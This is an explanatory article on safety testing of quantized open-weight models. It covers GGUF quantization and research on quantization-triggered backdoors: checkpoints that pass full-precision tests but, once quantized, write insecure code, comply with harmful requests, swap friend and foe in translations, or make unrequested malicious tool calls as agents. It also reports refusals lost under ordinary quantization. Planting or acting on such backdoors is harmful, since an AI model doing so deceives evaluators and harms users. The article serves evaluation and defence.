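# Safety Testing of Quantized Open-Weight Models: Evaluating the File People Run Instead of the Reference Checkpoint

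## What evaluators test and what users run

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. Most developers publish the weights as 16-bit numbers, and this full-precision release is called the reference checkpoint. Evaluators usually test the reference checkpoint for both capability and safety. To test safety, for example, they send it harmful requests and count how many it declines.

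Many users run a different file from the reference checkpoint. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops can spare, so people quantize it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4. Quantization slightly changes most of the numbers in the model, and the person who does it often has no connection to the developer. The program that runs the quantized weights also has its own settings and its own way of formatting a conversation for the model. The deployed artifact is everything that shapes the user's output, from the weights to the settings. Safety testing of quantized models is an attempt to find out how the deployed artifact behaves, instead of assuming that it behaves like the reference checkpoint.

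### From the developer's checkpoint to the user's machine

Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because its developers wrote a guide to quantizing it. They controlled every choice up to publication, training the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and releasing the checkpoint on Hugging Face, the main registry (a service that hosts models for download).

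Someone must then convert the checkpoint to GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. According to Hugging Face's format documentation, *GGUF*, a GGUF file holds the weights and a standardized set of metadata. The metadata include the configuration of the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that anyone can change the template with ordinary file-editing tools.

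The Qwen developers' guide, *llama.cpp*, gives a one-line command for producing the 16-bit GGUF file. A second command, llama-quantize, turns that file into a smaller one. The user chooses a quantization type, a preset such as Q8_0 or Q4_K_M in which the digit gives the approximate bits per weight. One 16-bit file can yield a dozen or more quantized files this way.

Anyone can run these two commands, and Hugging Face hosts an online tool, gguf-my-repo, for people who do not want to install anything. llama.cpp's maintainers provide scripts that check the conversion by comparing the converted model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token, with those of the original. After quantization, the maintainers sometimes also measure perplexity, which indicates how unlikely a given text is to the model. Neither check tests whether the model still declines harmful requests.

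Someone other than the model's developer often makes and uploads the quantized files. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on measuring the drift between two versions of a model, lists the GGUF repositories used in its experiments for seven models of about 8 billion parameters. Qwen made one of these repositories, and three independent uploaders, bartowski, mradermacher and QuantFactory, made the other six. In its guide, the Qwen team admits that "sometimes a particular mixture just does not work". The team leaves quantization types that fail out of its own repositories and suggests that readers look for a version from the community. A type that the developer tried and rejected can therefore still reach users under the model's name.

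Finally, the user loads the file in a runtime, the program that generates the text. Ollama, a popular application built on llama.cpp, can fetch any GGUF model from Hugging Face with a single command. By default, according to Hugging Face, the command fetches the Q4_K_M file if the repository has one and another reasonable type if it doesn't. Many users will therefore never have chosen a quantization type. The repository's owner can also add files that set the template, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and the sampling parameters. Ollama also runs its own registry, where any account holder can upload models for others to run.

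It is hard to establish how many people run such copies. Hugging Face has no single flag that marks a model as quantized, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched model names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit". The best figures come from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, who had access to the site's complete download history for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Among each week's most popular models, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. They also found that three organizations that repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These numbers cover image and video models as well as language models, and downloads only loosely reflect use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that automated systems inflate the counts, while a company that downloads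 a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one. It also finds that repackaged copies for local use are especially common for small, popular models, which fit on personal machines.

### How quantization works

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

Here w is the original weight, s is the step (usually called the scale), and ŵ is the value the runtime computes with. The file stores only the integer round(w/s) and the scale. A 4-bit integer can take 16 values, for example −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.28, a scale of 0.04 maps it to 7. A weight of 0.137 in the same group gives 0.137/0.04 = 3.425, which rounds to 3, and the runtime computes 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, an error of 0.017. Every other weight between 0.10 and 0.14 also becomes 0.12, so the differences among them are permanently lost.

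With 8 bits the integers reach 127, the scale shrinks to about 0.0022, and the same weight comes back as 0.1367, an error of 0.0003. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that each additional bit cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter.

GGUF types divide the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and give each block its own scale, because with one scale for a whole matrix, a single unusually large weight would force a coarse step on millions of small ones. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit to each, so Q8_0 takes 8.5 bits per weight instead of 8. The newer "K" types, such as Q4_K, group the blocks into super-blocks of 256 weights and compress the scales. Q4_K also stores a minimum for each block, so that the 16 values can cover a range that is not centred on zero.

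The final letter in a name like Q4_K_M (S, M or L for small, medium or large) indicates the mix of precisions used. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes Q4_K_M as keeping most of the weight matrices at 4 bits and some key ones at 6. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp's own documentation, *quantize*, lists an average of 4.89 bits per weight at Q4_K_M.

Some weights matter more than others, and the quantizer can account for this with an importance matrix. To compute one, a person runs the model on sample text and records how strongly each part of the network responds, which llama.cpp scores by summing the squared activations (the intermediate values inside the network). llama-quantize is then designed to keep the error low on the weights with high scores. Qwen advises using text that resembles the intended use, but whoever makes the file chooses the text. Two people can therefore quantize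 the same checkpoint to Q4_K_M and get different weights because they used different sample texts, or because one of them used none.

Users also encounter the names AWQ and GPTQ alongside the GGUF types. A GGUF type specifies how a file stores numbers, while AWQ and GPTQ are procedures for choosing the low-bit numbers. People mostly run the resulting checkpoints on graphics processors, with server software such as vLLM. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and limits the damage from rounding by using information about how sensitive each layer's output is to changes in its weights (the inverse Hessian). AWQ finds the channels with the largest activations and rescales the corresponding weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. The categories can overlap, since Qwen's guide includes a recipe for applying AWQ's scales before writing a GGUF file.

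A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, and halving the bits halves the size. The table compares these calculated sizes with the actual file sizes for Llama 3.1 8B, using llama.cpp's measurements converted to decimal gigabytes.

| Nominal precision | 8 billion weights | File for Llama 3.1 8B | Actual bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (F16) | 16 GB | 16.1 GB | 16.0 |
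| 8 bits (Q8_0) | 8 GB | 8.5 GB | 8.5 |
| 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 4 GB | 4.9 GB | 4.9 |

The runtime also needs some memory for the conversation. Newer models follow the same pattern. The Qwen3.5-9B file is 9.5 GB at Q8_0 and 5.7 GB at Q4_K_M, according to *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026). Only the second fits on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

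### Which precision evaluators test

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, now retired, was for several years the best-known public ranking of open-weight models. Its archived results record precision with labels such as "bfloat16", but Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Trade-Offs* that both versions of the leaderboard held only limited data on quantized models. Even a 4-bit entry did not necessarily describe a file that anyone could download. When sgjohnson requested a column for formats such as GGUF in *Can quantization format be added?*, a maintainer replied that "4bit" and "8bit" meant that the leaderboard's own servers had quantized the model on the fly. Only the "GPTQ" label meant that users had already quantized the model before the leaderboard tested it.

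Some developers do publish results by precision. For its Qwen2 models, Qwen's *Performance of Quantized Models* gives scores at bfloat16 and for GPTQ and AWQ versions. The 7-billion-parameter model averages 66.9 at bfloat16 and 64.1 with either 4-bit GPTQ or 4-bit AWQ. The page is marked as still needing an update for Qwen3. NVIDIA's more recent *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* is the model card for a Moonshot AI model that NVIDIA converted to its own 4-bit format. NVIDIA is unusually careful to state the baseline's precision, the copy's format, the runtime and the test hardware. The baseline is itself a 4-bit model, since a few developers now release their original weights in 4-bit form. But all of NVIDIA's benchmarks measure capability, such as answering science questions or writing scientific code, and Qwen's cover knowledge and instruction-following. Neither comparison shows whether the quantized copy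 refuses the same requests as the original.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce the result. The main details checked were temperature, top-p, maximum output length, prompt template and reasoning settings. Numerical precision is not among them, so an evaluator could report all five without identifying which version of the weights produced the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running evaluations, sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators report the exact quantized artifact, the calibration data, the precision, the engine and the hardware. They need to report these because the effects of quantization do not carry over reliably. For example,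 an AWQ version of Qwen3-14B had its largest drop on a coding benchmark, but an AWQ version of a Mistral model did not show the same pattern.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. When they published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so there were no third-party copies to test. The agencies ran only some of their evaluations because of the model's hosting setup, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up about 1.4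 terabytes even at 4 bits, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which may choose its own precision.

CAISI has also evaluated models after their release, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Readers will remember a finding like this as a fact about "Kimi K2 Thinking", a name used for both the developer's checkpoint and every copy others have made from it.

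Carrying results over in this way is understandable, because moderate quantization often changes capability benchmark scores little. Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B in 13 GGUF types and found that its average over five benchmarks fell from 69.5 at 16 bits to 69.2 at Q4_K_M and 65.5 at Q3_K_S, the smallest type tested. The loss also depends on model size. With 4-bit GPTQ, Lee and colleagues found that the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 78.8 to 78.5, while that of a 1-billion-parameter one fell from 47.8 to 37.7. Someone who has seen only the small drops may reasonably conclude that a 4-bit copy is the same model in a smaller file. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes the resulting shortcut, in which a team checks that the compressed model has kept its general quality and treats this as evidence that it has kept its safety too.

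To infer that quantized copies would pass a safety test because the reference checkpoint did, one must assume that quantization preserves the behaviour the test measured. An attacker can make that assumption false by preparing a checkpoint that misbehaves only after someone quantizes it. Ordinary rounding error can also make it false.

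## Why a full-precision test cannot rule out an attack that quantization activates

An attack can stay hidden until quantization because rounding turns many different full-precision models into the same quantized model. Suppose a toy model has two weights and misbehaves if their sum exceeds 0.55. Someone publishes it with both weights set to 0.26. The sum is 0.52, so the model passes a full-precision safety test. A user then quantizes it with a step of 0.1. Both weights round to 0.3, the sum becomes 0.6, and the model misbehaves.

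The full-precision test did not detect this. The weights (0.24, 0.24) also pass, with a sum of 0.48, but they round to 0.2, giving a harmless quantized sum of 0.40. The weights (0.29, 0.29) fail, with a sum of 0.58, yet they produce the same quantized model as (0.26, 0.26), because every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. An attacker can therefore start with (0.29, 0.29) and lower both weights to 0.26, so that the checkpoint passes the test while its quantized form stays the same.

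Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, state the argument for models of any size. They write Q for a quantization method and Q(M) for the quantized form of a model M. The equivalence class of M contains every full-precision model with the same quantized form:

E_Q(M) = { M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M) }

In the toy example, the class is a square because each of the two weights can lie between 0.25 and 0.35. For a model with d weights, the class is a d-dimensional box with one interval per weight.

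Their Proposition 1 states that such a class contains two models, M₁ and M₂, that give different outputs on at least one input. To prove it, they take an input and a weight that affects the model's output on that input. The weight can change slightly without rounding to a different value. Such a change alters the model's output but not its quantized form, so the models before and after the change belong to the same class and behave differently. Their shared quantized form gives only one output on that input, which must differ from the output of at least one of them.

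This result is weaker than it may sound, because the two outputs might differ only by a tiny amount in one raw score, and the proof does not show that the difference is harmful. An attacker needs a checkpoint that behaves well on all the usual tests but does serious damage once quantized. Billions of weights give attackers many possible checkpoints to search, but only experiments can establish whether they can find one that works.

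### Attacks on language models

The first experiments were on image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes an early attack, *Qu-ANTI-zation*, that used rounding to make a compressed classifier mislabel chosen images. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to attack language models this way. They made a model misbehave, calculated how far each full-precision weight could move without changing the quantized model, and then retrained the full-precision model to behave well within those limits. They targeted three simple quantization methods that users often apply themselves when they load a model: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4.

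In their main experiment, the researchers asked code-writing models to complete programs in which four known kinds of security flaw could arise, and counted the completions without a flaw. The original StarCoder-3b, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. The attacked version did so 82.6% of the time at full precision, but only 2.8% of the time when quantized to 8 bits with LLM.int8(). A full-precision comparison would therefore have favored the attacked model. The two 4-bit versions scored slightly higher than the 8-bit one, at 5.6% and 7.2%, so the extra bits gave no protection.

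The attack could plant other behaviour too. An attacked Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in up to 74.7% once quantized. Another attacked version refused 0.73% of ordinary instructions at full precision and up to 39.1% once quantized. The McDonald's attack worked about as well on Phi-3-mini, even though its developer had trained that model for safety.

Most people who run models in llama.cpp or Ollama use GGUF files, and the K types in that format are harder to attack. The quantizer chooses each block's scale by optimizing over all the weights in the block, so moving one weight can change how its neighbours round. This makes it infeasible to compute the exact intervals within which the weights can move without changing the quantized model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that estimated intervals were good enough. They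 prepared checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B to misbehave under nine K types at once. The table gives their results for five of the nine, with a separate attack in each column.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Secure code | Harmless requests refused | Answers naming McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Attacked, full precision | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Attacked, Q2_K | 23.1% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
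| Attacked, Q3_K_M | 27.3% | 24.6% | 57.9% |
| Attacked, Q4_K_M | 36.1% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| Attacked, Q5_K_M | 32.6% | 22.1% | 82.7% |
| Attacked, Q6_K | 30.8% | 23.5% | 55.9% |

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to the refusal tests that evaluators run. The researchers attacked four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, targeting only Q4_K_M, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. At full precision the rate was between 0% and 14.7%, similar to or lower than the original models' rates. At Q4_K_M it was between 75.0% and 93.7%, while general knowledge scores hardly changed.

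Other groups have reproduced attacks of this kind. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, ran three of them on four models of up to 3 billion parameters while testing a defence. With the 2024 attack, no harmful requests succeeded at full precision, but 82% to 89% did after quantization. Planting a phrase succeeded less often, 16% to 38% of the time. They also ran the attack from *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, which was designed to survive further fine-tuning by someone else. It raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 4% to between 78% and 85%.

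Dardini and colleagues applied the attack to two Meta translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with just over a billion parameters. The models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian, and the attack aimed to make the quantized versions swap friend and foe, so that "Friendly forces approaching from north" would become a report of hostile forces. On 1,000 test messages, neither model inverted any friend-or-foe terms at full precision. NLLB-200 inverted 55.96% of the terms under LLM.int8() and 82.27% under NF4, while M2M100 inverted 83.32% and 85.02%, respectively.

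These figures should be treated with some caution because the researchers generated the messages from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn, and ran each experiment only once. LLM.int8() also lowered both models' scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than 5 points, so an ordinary quality check on the quantized model might have raised suspicion.

Their second experiment is harder to interpret. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models to summarize political texts with a right-wing slant after quantization, and a separate classifier measured a shift of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used left-wing texts to hide the slant at full precision, so the full-precision models may have leaned left. The experiment shows that the two versions differ, but not that either was neutral.

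Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, attacked models that work as agents. Such models call tools such as a payment function, often with no person checking each call, so a malicious call can do harm directly, whereas a wrong translation must first mislead a reader. Copying the 2024 attack failed. The quantized models still tried to carry out the malicious action, but they had become so bad at formatting tool calls that nobody would have deployed them. A more selective version of the attack fixed this. It also used a trigger phrase, so that a malicious call normally required both quantization and the phrase. Across six models of up to 9 billion parameters, no triggered test input produced the malicious call at full precision. After quantization, between 76% and 100% did, under whichever of three methods was worst for that model and task.

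### Attackers who must guess the quantizer

In most of these experiments, the attackers prepared for particular quantization methods and measured success under those same methods. Dardini and colleagues call an attacker in this position an insider, such as a vendor or integrator who knows how the customer will compress the model. An outsider uploads a checkpoint to a public registry and has to guess how other people will quantize it.

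An attacker may not find it very hard to guess which quantization type people will run. Q4_K_M is Ollama's usual default, and Egashira and colleagues' GGUF attack covered that type and eight others with one checkpoint. Covering all nine made the attack somewhat weaker. At Q4_K_M, a checkpoint aimed only at that type reduced secure code to 20.0%, compared with 36.1% for the checkpoint aimed at all nine.

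An outsider can also attack through a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that customizes a base model for some task. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tampered only with the adapter and left the base model and its quantization untouched. They trained the adapter to respond to the small differences between the base model's original weights and its rounded ones. At full precision, one of their adapters, a content filter for Llama 3.1 8B, let through 7.33% of the prohibited requests they were targeting, the same share as the untampered filter it was based on. Under five 4-bit methods, it let through between 47.67% and 94.00%.

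The table shows what happened when researchers ran attacks under quantization methods for which they had not prepared them.

| Attack | Prepared for | Success there | Also tried on | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dardini and colleagues, NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 84.0% | NF4 | 46.3% |
| | | | FP4 | 5.1% |
| Dardini and colleagues, M2M100 | 8-bit | 86.4% | NF4 | 5.5% |
| Liu and Yan, agents | NF4, FP4, 8-bit | 76–100% | AWQ | 87% |
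| | | | GPTQ | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, adapters | Five 4-bit methods | 48–100% | GGUF Q4_K_M | 44–55% |
| | | | LLM.int8() | 12–16% |

Whether an attack carries over to another quantization method depends on how the new method's intervals overlap with the old one's, and the number of bits does not predict it. NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, but the attack on NLLB-200 kept more than half its strength under one and almost none under the other. The attack on the political summaries did not carry over to NF4, where both models fell on the other side of neutral. Attacks can also exceed the low figures in the table. Dardini and colleagues raised NLLB-200's inversion rate under NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8% by changing which parts of the model they retrained, though the same change did little for M2M100.

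GPTQ stopped the attack on agents because, after rounding each weight, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. A weight's final value therefore depends on other weights, and keeping each weight inside its own interval no longer guarantees the same quantized model. AWQ rounds each weight independently once it has set its scales, so the attack survived.

*Widening the Gap*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes an attack that works across AWQ, GPTQ and the I types of GGUF. Earlier attacks had consistently failed on these more sophisticated methods, so there is now much less reason to think they are safe. The new attack relies on outliers instead of intervals. An outlier raises the scale for its whole group, which can make smaller weights round to zero. In the earlier 4-bit example, where the largest weight was 0.28, a weight of 0.137 became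 0.12. If someone puts a weight of 2.8 in the same group, the scale rises from 0.04 to 0.4 and 0.137 rounds to zero. An attacker who chooses where to put the outliers can therefore choose which weights become zero when someone quantizes the model.

### What a tester can conclude

Testing one quantized version of a model does not show that the others are safe. The M2M100 checkpoint in the table inverts about 5% of the friend-or-foe terms at 4 bits and 86% at 8 bits. A team that tested only the 4-bit version, assuming that the most heavily compressed version would be the worst, might put the inversions down to ordinary error and miss the much higher rate in the 8-bit version, which most people would consider the safer choice.

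A quantized file can be malicious even if the person who made it is honest. In the scenario for Egashira and colleagues' GGUF attack, a well-meaning volunteer downloads the poisoned checkpoint, runs the standard tools and unknowingly uploads malicious files. Anyone who repeats the quantization as a check will get the same malicious file, so a match shows only that the file came from that checkpoint. In other attacks, the attacker runs the quantizer. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) demonstrates this on VGG-16, an image classifier, by controlling whether individual weights round up or down. The attack always succeeded and reduced the classifier's accuracy by 0.8%. Because it leaves the original checkpoint unchanged, an honest quantization of that checkpoint would produce a different file.

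Liu and Yan tested whether a poisoned checkpoint could be detected from its weights, for example by looking for an unusual number close to the edge of a rounding interval. On two of their models, this and several related statistics agreed to three or four significant figures between the attacked and clean weights. The attack depends on which interval each weight falls in and doesn't need to push weights towards the edges.

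That leaves testing the quantized model itself. According to Dardini and colleagues, such testing would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. Li and colleagues compared each adapter's decisions before and after quantization, and rejected the malicious ones in 99% to 100% of trials and the honest ones in at most 4%. But in both cases the test questions covered the subject of the attack. A tester who doesn't know what to look for may never ask the right question, and if the attack also needs a rare trigger phrase, exposing it can take a very large number of prompts.

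Even a test of the quantized model can miss an attack if the prompts leave out the tool that the attack targets. Liu and Yan ran one 9-billion-parameter checkpoint at 16 bits on one server and under NF4 on another. They gave both models a prompt without the trigger phrase, asking for the return on a $1,000 deposit. The 16-bit model called the investment calculator and stopped. The NF4 model called the calculator and then sent a string of unrequested reports to a diagnostic tool, which the researchers had chosen as the target of the attack. It did this in all ten runs, but these amount to little more than one observation because they used temperature 0, which makes a model nearly deterministic. The researchers' own benchmark had found no such calls from the same NF4 model on inputs without the trigger, but the benchmark prompts had not included the diagnostic tool in the list of tools that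 the model could use.

People who quantize a suspicious checkpoint can also try to remove the attack first. Adding a little random noise to the weights pushes some of them out of the intervals that the attacker chose. In Egashira and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code from the 8-bit version of an attacked model from 18.5% to 97.5%, with almost no loss of quality. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to program, and the right amount varies from model to model. Seo and colleagues instead compute a small correction from the full-precision weights and attach it to the quantized model. The correction suppressed all three interval-based attacks they tested, and it also worked against the outlier attack, against which existing defences mostly failed. It can be applied without knowing whether the checkpoint is poisoned, but computing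 it requires the full-precision weights, which a user who has downloaded only a GGUF file doesn't have.

### From the laboratory to public registries

The evidence described here is limited to models that researchers poisoned in laboratories, and none of the language models had more than 9 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues' 2024 paper left out models of around 70 billion parameters because the team lacked the computing power. Larger models have more weights to adjust, which might make the attack easier, but that is a guess.

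These experiments provide no evidence that anyone has publicly released such a checkpoint, and Liu and Yan state that they do not claim any particular public model is poisoned. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people have looked. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues described thorough testing of quantized versions as entirely absent from the popular registries. A poisoned model would look normal, or better than normal, to anyone who tested it only at full precision. Other kinds of malicious upload do occur, and Li and colleagues cite a survey of public registries that found malicious files among hundreds of thousands of hosted models.

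The attack would not take long to carry out. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the step that hides the bad behaviour took Egashira and colleagues 1 hour and 24 minutes, only 18 minutes longer than ordinary fine-tuning. They have published their code. Getting people to download the resulting checkpoint is probably harder, but good scores on full-precision leaderboards would help.

Attacks on whole checkpoints also require control of the weights that people later quantize. To poison a checkpoint that comes directly from Meta or Alibaba, an attacker would have to work inside the company or tamper with the release. Users who dismiss that possibility are relying on their trust in the developer, which may well be justified, and the safety test adds little evidence either way. They have no such trust in the source when a fine-tuned model comes from an unknown account. A competent attacker would make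 sure the checkpoint passed at full precision before uploading it, so one would expect a pass whether or not the model is poisoned.

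## How ordinary quantization changes safety behaviour without an attacker

Quantization can change how often a model refuses requests even when the developer trained it in good faith and a volunteer quantized it correctly with standard tools. Rounding changes most of the weights, and the model's refusals depend on those weights. Published measurements of the effect on refusals range from almost nothing to a loss of 68 percentage points, and some quantized copies refuse more than the original.

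### Refusals lost while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports the largest losses. In it, Sahil Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested 51 combinations of model and quantization type. The six models had 1 to 7 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Kadadekar ran them as GGUF files from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and also made 11 copies with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. Each combination answered about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores included BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text.

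Kadadekar calls a combination a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points from the baseline, or rises, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A team that checked quality first would probably approve such a copy. Nine combinations met the definition. Mistral 7B at Q2_K narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Type | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
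|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are in the table. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. A team could not correct for the problem by learning how quality and safety usually move together, because the relationship varies by model. Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure, and in each of the 36 pairs the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

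The milder GGUF types changed refusal rates much less. An AI judge, Gemma 3 12B, also labelled the replies. By its labels, no file at Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after combining all the safety checks, and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest type a team might accept after a review.

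The way a study counts refusals can matter more than any of these differences. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the refusal rates from simple pattern matching and the AI judge differed by 65 percentage points. The hidden dangers seem more reliable, because a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and none of the ten combinations in the table changed category. But no person checked the labels, and two AI judges can make the same mistakes. All the prompts were single-turn and in English.

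Kadadekar also looked for a cheap warning sign in how the models word their refusals. A well-trained model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways, and the dangerous copies had lost this habit. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the commonest opening fell by 33.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four such changes:

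RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one of four measures, scaled from 0 to 1 across the study. The measures are the share of the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, the variety of openings (measured as entropy) and the length of refusals. Each weight w depends on how closely the change in its measure tracked the loss of refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index classed 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low-risk and flagged all ten in the table for full testing. It did equally well when Kadadekar recalculated the weights for each copy using only the other 44.

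The index is less useful than this record suggests. Kadadekar chose the four features and the cutoff using the same 45 copies, and advises recalibrating the index for any other setup. The raw change in refusal rate alone caught eight of the ten. A tester can calculate the index only after sending harmful requests to the quantized model, and by then can score the replies directly.

### Studies that found smaller changes

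Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also tested AWQ and GPTQ, but on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of safe replies on MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages.

| Model | Language | Full precision | LLM.int8() | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
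| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| | Korean | 50.9 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| | Arabic | 57.1 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| | Korean | 15.2 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| | Arabic | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| | Korean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| | Arabic | 81.4 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

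In English, the 4-bit copies of Gemma and Qwen were as safe as the originals, and only Llama lost more than a point. Two 8-bit methods, LLM.int8() and FP8, stayed within 4 points of full precision in every language. The researchers still conclude that quantization generally makes models less safe, and their best support is the Korean and Arabic results. The GPTQ copy of Llama dropped 16.5 points in Arabic, which an English-only test would have missed. That copy also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so it may simply have been a bad build.

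In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 1,067 difficult safety prompts. They judged 90.6% of replies safe at 16 bits and 90.8% safe at 4 bits with a quantization method called QUIK. At 2 bits, with another method called QUIP#, the share fell to 78.8%, partly because more replies were gibberish.

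A quantization method that preserves safety well on one model can do worse on another. AWQ reduced safety more than QUIK on Llama, but QUIK was the worst of the three 4-bit methods on Mistral 7B. There it reduced the share of replies an AI judge rated safe from 84.8% to 76.4%, while AWQ reduced it by less than 2 percentage points.

### How much of the drift is noise

Results that vary this much might mean that quantization affects a model only as any other disturbance of the same size would. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this on three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the quantized copies were made with mlx-lm, a toolkit for running models on Apple computers.

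Some of the change behaved like noise. Kaya started each model's answer to 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and an AI judge assessed whether the model went on to comply. Running the same 16-bit weights again produced identical text. The 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the 16-bit weights on 3% to 10% of requests, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, and no model's overall compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. An evaluator would therefore have been wrong to treat individual changed answers as evidence of damage.

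Two of the 4-bit copies did shift overall, in opposite directions. With the compliant opening in place, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own reading of a sample put the increase at 19.4 points, but with a range of 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B did not change on this test, but when it could write its own opening, it complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

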